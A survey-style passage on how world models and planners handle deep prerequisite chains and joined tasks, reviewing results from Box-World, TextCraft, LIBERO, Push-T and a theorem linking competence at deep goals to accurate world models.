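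Planners usually improve on randomly drawn action sequences by trying variations of the best ones. This works well if near misses score higher than hopeless attempts, but prerequisites often prevent that. In the crafting world, a sequence with a wrong first action and three right ones leaves the agent with nothing.

A large search also makes the model's errors more harmful. Suppose a planner checks all 256 sequences, and the model correctly predicts success for the one that works but also predicts it for 3% of the 255 that fail. The planner then has about eight plans that fail and one that works. If it picks among them at random, it will be wrong almost nine times in ten, even though the model's predictions are correct for 97% of the sequences. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a powerful planner finds "wormholes", shortcuts that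 exist only in the model.

A correct prerequisite graph removes most of this search. The planner works backwards from the goal and keeps only the items that the goal requires, directly or indirectly. It then works forwards, considering only items on the frontier. In the crafting world, this leaves one sequence. Adding ten kinds of flower to pick would raise the number of four-action sequences to 14^4 = 38,416, but the graph would still leave only one.

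A prerequisite graph helps less in richer worlds. The agent can get two items that don't depend on each other in either order, but choosing between different ways to meet a requirement is harder. If each of ten requirements can be met in two ways, there are 1,024 combinations, and some may take much more work than others. A plain graph leaves out quantities, so the agent can't tell from it that building a table will use up the wood for its pickaxe. The agent also still has to find its way to each material. Even with correct graphs, the subtask-graph agent NSGS did worse as the graphs got deeper.

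### Deeper chains of familiar steps

*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Box-World, an early test of depth. Box-World is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still good. The agent moves around a small grid of locked boxes, and each key opens a lock of its own colour. Each box contains another key, except the last, which contains a gem. A key works only once, so opening a box on a side branch can make the level impossible to finish.

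The agents trained on levels that required at most four boxes and were then tested on levels that required six, eight or ten. An agent whose network compared objects in pairs solved more than 88% of levels at each of these lengths. An agent without that component solved 5% of levels with six boxes and none of the longer ones. In another test, the solution used a combination of key and lock that had led only to dead ends in training. The first agent solved 97% of these levels and the second solved 13%.

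Neither agent had a world model, so an agent can handle longer chains without predicting what its actions will do. Box-World makes this easier because colours must match in every level and the screen shows the whole prerequisite graph, so the agent never has to remember or discover a requirement.

In TextCraft, the text game of Minecraft recipes, depth refers to the recipe tree. A beehive needs planks and honeycomb, which the agent may have to craft first. Prasad and colleagues created the game in 2023 to test ADaPT, their method for splitting up tasks. A language model first attempts the whole task. If it reports failure, ADaPT uses another prompt to divide the task into a few subtasks and handles each one the same way, up to a fixed number of levels. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with GPT-3.5.

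| Recipe depth | ReAct | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.9 | 78.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 38.7 |

ADaPT split harder recipes further, going down an average of 1.9 levels to succeed at depth two and 2.8 at depth three. These averages leave out depth four, which had only 11 tasks. ADaPT solved 52% of all the test tasks, while a method that made one plan at the start and never revised it solved 27%.

Neither ReAct nor ADaPT uses a learned world model or was first trained on shallow recipes. The results therefore show that deeper recipes were harder for GPT-3.5, but not how well an agent extends what it learned on short chains to longer ones.

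*Think Once, Act Fast* (Lai, Li and Liu, 2026) tests whether agents can handle longer chains of prerequisites than those they trained on. The training set has 200 TextCraft tasks with recipe depths of two to four. One test set has 150 new tasks in the same range, and the other has 150 tasks with depths of five and six. All three sets share the same items and crafting rules. The recipes are synthetic and use names such as "a1_i2", so a language model can't rely on what it has read about Minecraft.

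In JevRSI, a fast decision model picks each action while a larger language model writes aids for it in the background. One aid is a world model, a Python program that predicts the immediate result of each legal action. The language model revises this program when a prediction is wrong. The other aids are written advice and a program that tracks progress. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

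| What chooses the actions | Depths 2 to 4 | Depths 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 55.3 |
| StartLux-27B, a decision model, without aids | 100 | 62.7 |
| StartLux-27B with aids written by Qwen | 100 | 70.7 |
| StartLux-9B without aids | 86.0 | 4.7 |
| StartLux-9B with aids written by Qwen | 94.7 | 6.0 |

The first five agents all scored perfectly at familiar depths but differed by up to 27 points on deeper recipes, so a perfect score on short chains is weak evidence of how well an agent will do on long ones.

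A constant error rate per level doesn't fit these results. If Qwen's 55.3% success rate came from independent errors over six levels, Qwen would be right about 91% of the time at each level and would fail about a quarter of the tasks at depth three. It failed none of the tasks at depths two to four. This may be because recipe trees branch, so the number of crafting steps can grow much faster than the depth. If every recipe needed two crafted ingredients, four levels would take 15 crafts and six levels would take 63.

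The world model's role in this is uncertain. With Qwen's aids, StartLux-27B solved 12 more of the 150 deep tasks, a difference small enough that chance could explain much of it. Removing the world model lowered success in every ablation test, but the largest drop, from 64.0% to 37.3%, was in BabyAI, a gridworld with written instructions. The program also looks only one step ahead, so the experiment doesn't test long rollouts. Every agent receives a list of legal actions, so it doesn't have to identify which actions are applicable.

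Combining StartLux-27B with a language model can make it perform worse. Lai and colleagues tested two other ways of combining them, which solved 1.3% and 4.0% of the deep tasks, whereas StartLux-27B solved 62.7% by itself.

### Joining familiar segments

Robots can fail when moving from one familiar task to the next. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) tested robots on five new tasks, each made by joining two tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. Policies trained to imitate experts often completed the first part and then barely moved. Their training data never showed how to get from the end of one task to the start of the next.

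World Action Planner searches for that missing movement in a learned world model:

1. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, proposes a goal for the gripper, such as a position above a mug.
2. The world model generates a video of what would happen.
3. The vision-language model looks for problems in the video, such as a collision, and corrects the goal.
4. The planner imagines several nearby goals. If it has a learned grasping policy, it also imagines what that policy would do from each one.
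5. The robot carries out the most promising option, and the process starts again.

The table shows average success rates in percent. DREAMSTEER uses a world model to choose among actions that an imitation policy proposes.

| Method | Two familiar tasks joined | New layouts | New tasks | New tasks on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, an imitation policy | 9.6 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| DREAMSTEER | 20.0 | 10.7 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
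| The same planner without imagined rollouts | 42.0 | 37.7 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| World Action Planner | 72.0 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |

The systems in the last two rows use the same vision-language model and grasping policy, so the rise from 42% to 72% is good evidence that checking plans in a world model helps an agent join familiar tasks.

The quality of the search mattered too. An earlier planner, VLMPC, used the true outcomes from the simulator instead of predictions, but its search was less efficient. It solved 46% of the joined tasks when it compared 16 samples, while World Action Planner solved 72% with six samples and predicted outcomes. Zhang and colleagues also show why adding candidates soon helps little. When N candidates are spread over a k-dimensional space of goals, the spacing between them shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k), so in three dimensions, halving the spacing takes eight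 times as many candidates.

They argue that planners have a further advantage when there are many tasks, because an agent can learn about the world all the tasks share from every transition it observes, while an expert's action is directly useful only for the task it came from. Their proof assumes that the dynamics stay the same and that the planner can recognise success on a new task. The experiments join only two parts at a time, so they are better evidence about unfamiliar combinations than about longer chains of prerequisites.

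Zhou and colleagues tested greater distances with ID-WM, a planner that divides the search between two models. The high-level model generates states that the agent could reach within 25 steps, without specifying the actions. The planner combines five of these states into a route towards the goal, so it searches over five choices instead of up to 125 actions. A low-level world model then finds the actions that lead from each state to the next, and the planner makes a new route after finishing the old one. To discourage wormholes, the planner penalises inputs that the high-level model would rarely have received in training.

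The table shows success rates in percent on Push-T, the block-pushing task, when the planners work from images. HWM also plans at two levels, but its high-level model works with compressed sequences of actions.

| Distance to the goal | DINO-WM | HWM | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84 | 96 | 90 |
| 50 steps | 16 | 46 | 60 |
| 75 steps | 0 | 14 | 50 |
| Random start and goal | 0 | 2 | 26 |

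ID-WM uses DINO-WM as its low-level model here, so the difference between them comes from the extra level of planning. If a 50-step task were equivalent to two independent 25-step tasks, DINO-WM would solve 71%. It solved 16%, which suggests that its search or its predictions become much less reliable as the distance grows. The same calculation for ID-WM gives 81% at 50 steps and 73% at 75. It solved 60% and 50%, which are much smaller shortfalls than DINO-WM's.

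When ID-WM received the true state instead of images, it succeeded almost every time, even for goals 150 steps away, so much of its remaining difficulty probably comes from working with images. Like AnyGoal, these tests set new goals under the same physics, and no step unlocks an item or ability that a later step needs.

### Predicting the right future and finding the right action

An agent can also imagine a suitable future without knowing how to bring it about. World action models are policies that predict future images and use features of those predictions to choose actions, so a failure could come from either the predicted future or the choice of action. To separate the two, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, trained a model called AoE to infer which action leads from one image to the next. They then kept AoE fixed and changed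 only the source of the images. The table shows success rates in percent on LIBERO tasks.

| Source of the robot's actions | Average | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions, replayed | 72.3 | 57.8 |
| AoE, from recorded images | 57.0 | 29.2 |
| AoE, from images predicted by Cosmos | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AoE, from images predicted by Cosmos after extra training | 51.7 | 23.2 |

The recorded images show what actually happened next, so the difference between the first two rows comes from errors in recovering actions. These errors halve success on the long tasks, where small mistakes have more time to accumulate. The much larger drop in the third row comes from the predicted images. Cosmos, a video model, generated plausible backgrounds but often gave the gripper impossible fingers or positions.

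The extra training penalises Cosmos when AoE recovers the wrong action from a predicted image. This focuses the model on details that matter for control, and it raised average success almost to the level achieved with recorded images. But AoE was used for both training and evaluation, so the results may overstate the trained model's performance. Cosmos also predicts from a written instruction here rather than a candidate action, so it is not the kind of world model that a planner can use to compare alternative actions.

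### When correct structure goes unused

A planning algorithm can apply a prerequisite graph automatically, but a language-model agent has to find the graph in its prompt and act on it. Song and Cai studied this in systems where an action in one part affects what is possible in another, such as an online shop with separate services for payment, stock and shipping. A record may show that payment comes before shipping without showing whether payment makes shipping possible. They prove that if a hidden factor influences both the recorded actions and their results, a model trained only on those records can keep making wrong predictions when the agent chooses its own actions, however many records it has.

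The experiments compare prompts that contain only past events with prompts that also list causal links, either recovered from data or supplied by an oracle. In API-Bank, where agents call software tools, success rose from 3.6% (7 of 194) with no links to 4.6% (9) with recovered links and 5.7% (11) with oracle links, but this trend could easily be chance. In ALFWorld, as the share of correct links rose from none to all across five levels, success was 30%, 45%, 20%, 35% and 40%, with no clear trend. In a simulated shop from the τ-bench benchmark, adding links made the agent do worse until the prompt also included a short reminder to focus on the customer's main goal.

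Song and Cai conclude that correct causal structure helps only if it is in a form the agent can use when choosing an action. They present their experiments as small diagnostic tests, and the results are too noisy to establish this alone, but the conclusion fits stronger evidence from other systems. NSGS had to learn from GRProp how to use the correct graphs it received, and WALL-E 2.0's rules helped more when they were used to correct the world model than when they were only in the agent's prompt.

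### What competence at deep goals implies

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, runs in the opposite direction, from good behaviour to a good model. They prove that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of deep goals, its choices contain an accurate model of the environment's transitions. The theorem makes three sets of assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and at least two actions. Its transition function never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
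- The goals include every sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a state or taking a certain action there, as well as either-or choices between such sequences.
- For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

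√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an outcome that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound falls from 0.24 at n = 11 to 0.07 at n = 101 and 0.02 at n = 1,001. An agent therefore needs a more accurate model to be competent at deeper goals.

The proof uses a kind of bet. Suppose we want to know how often an action yields a sapling. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: try the action 50 times and get a sapling at most k times, or try it 50 times and get a sapling more than k times. The agent's first move shows which option it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the likelier option, so its choice switches when k is near the typical number of saplings. If it switches at about five, the probability must be about 10%.

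Depth in this theorem differs from compositional depth, since trying one action 50 times counts as a very deep goal even though no item unlocks another. The result still requires some depth. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal of depth one without its choices revealing the transition probabilities.

The theorem's assumptions exclude many of the worlds discussed here. In the crafting world, the agent can't return to having no wood, so it can't get from every state to every other unless the world resets. Crafter hides most of the map, so the agent can't observe the full state. The theorem also requires competence at every goal in a very large set, while a benchmark usually tests a few. It applies to one fixed environment, so an agent that meets all the conditions isn't guaranteed to succeed after a recipe changes. The agent also doesn't need a separate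 component that makes predictions, because the information needed for them may exist only in how it chooses actions.

An accurate transition model does not make an agent competent. The agent may never use the model, or it may run out of time to search, as the planner often did with Conditional-SAM's accurate rules in Nurikabe. Small errors in each transition can also compound into a large one over a long chain. Even an agent that knows every transition exactly must still find a good sequence of actions, which is why someone who knows all the rules of chess can still play badly.
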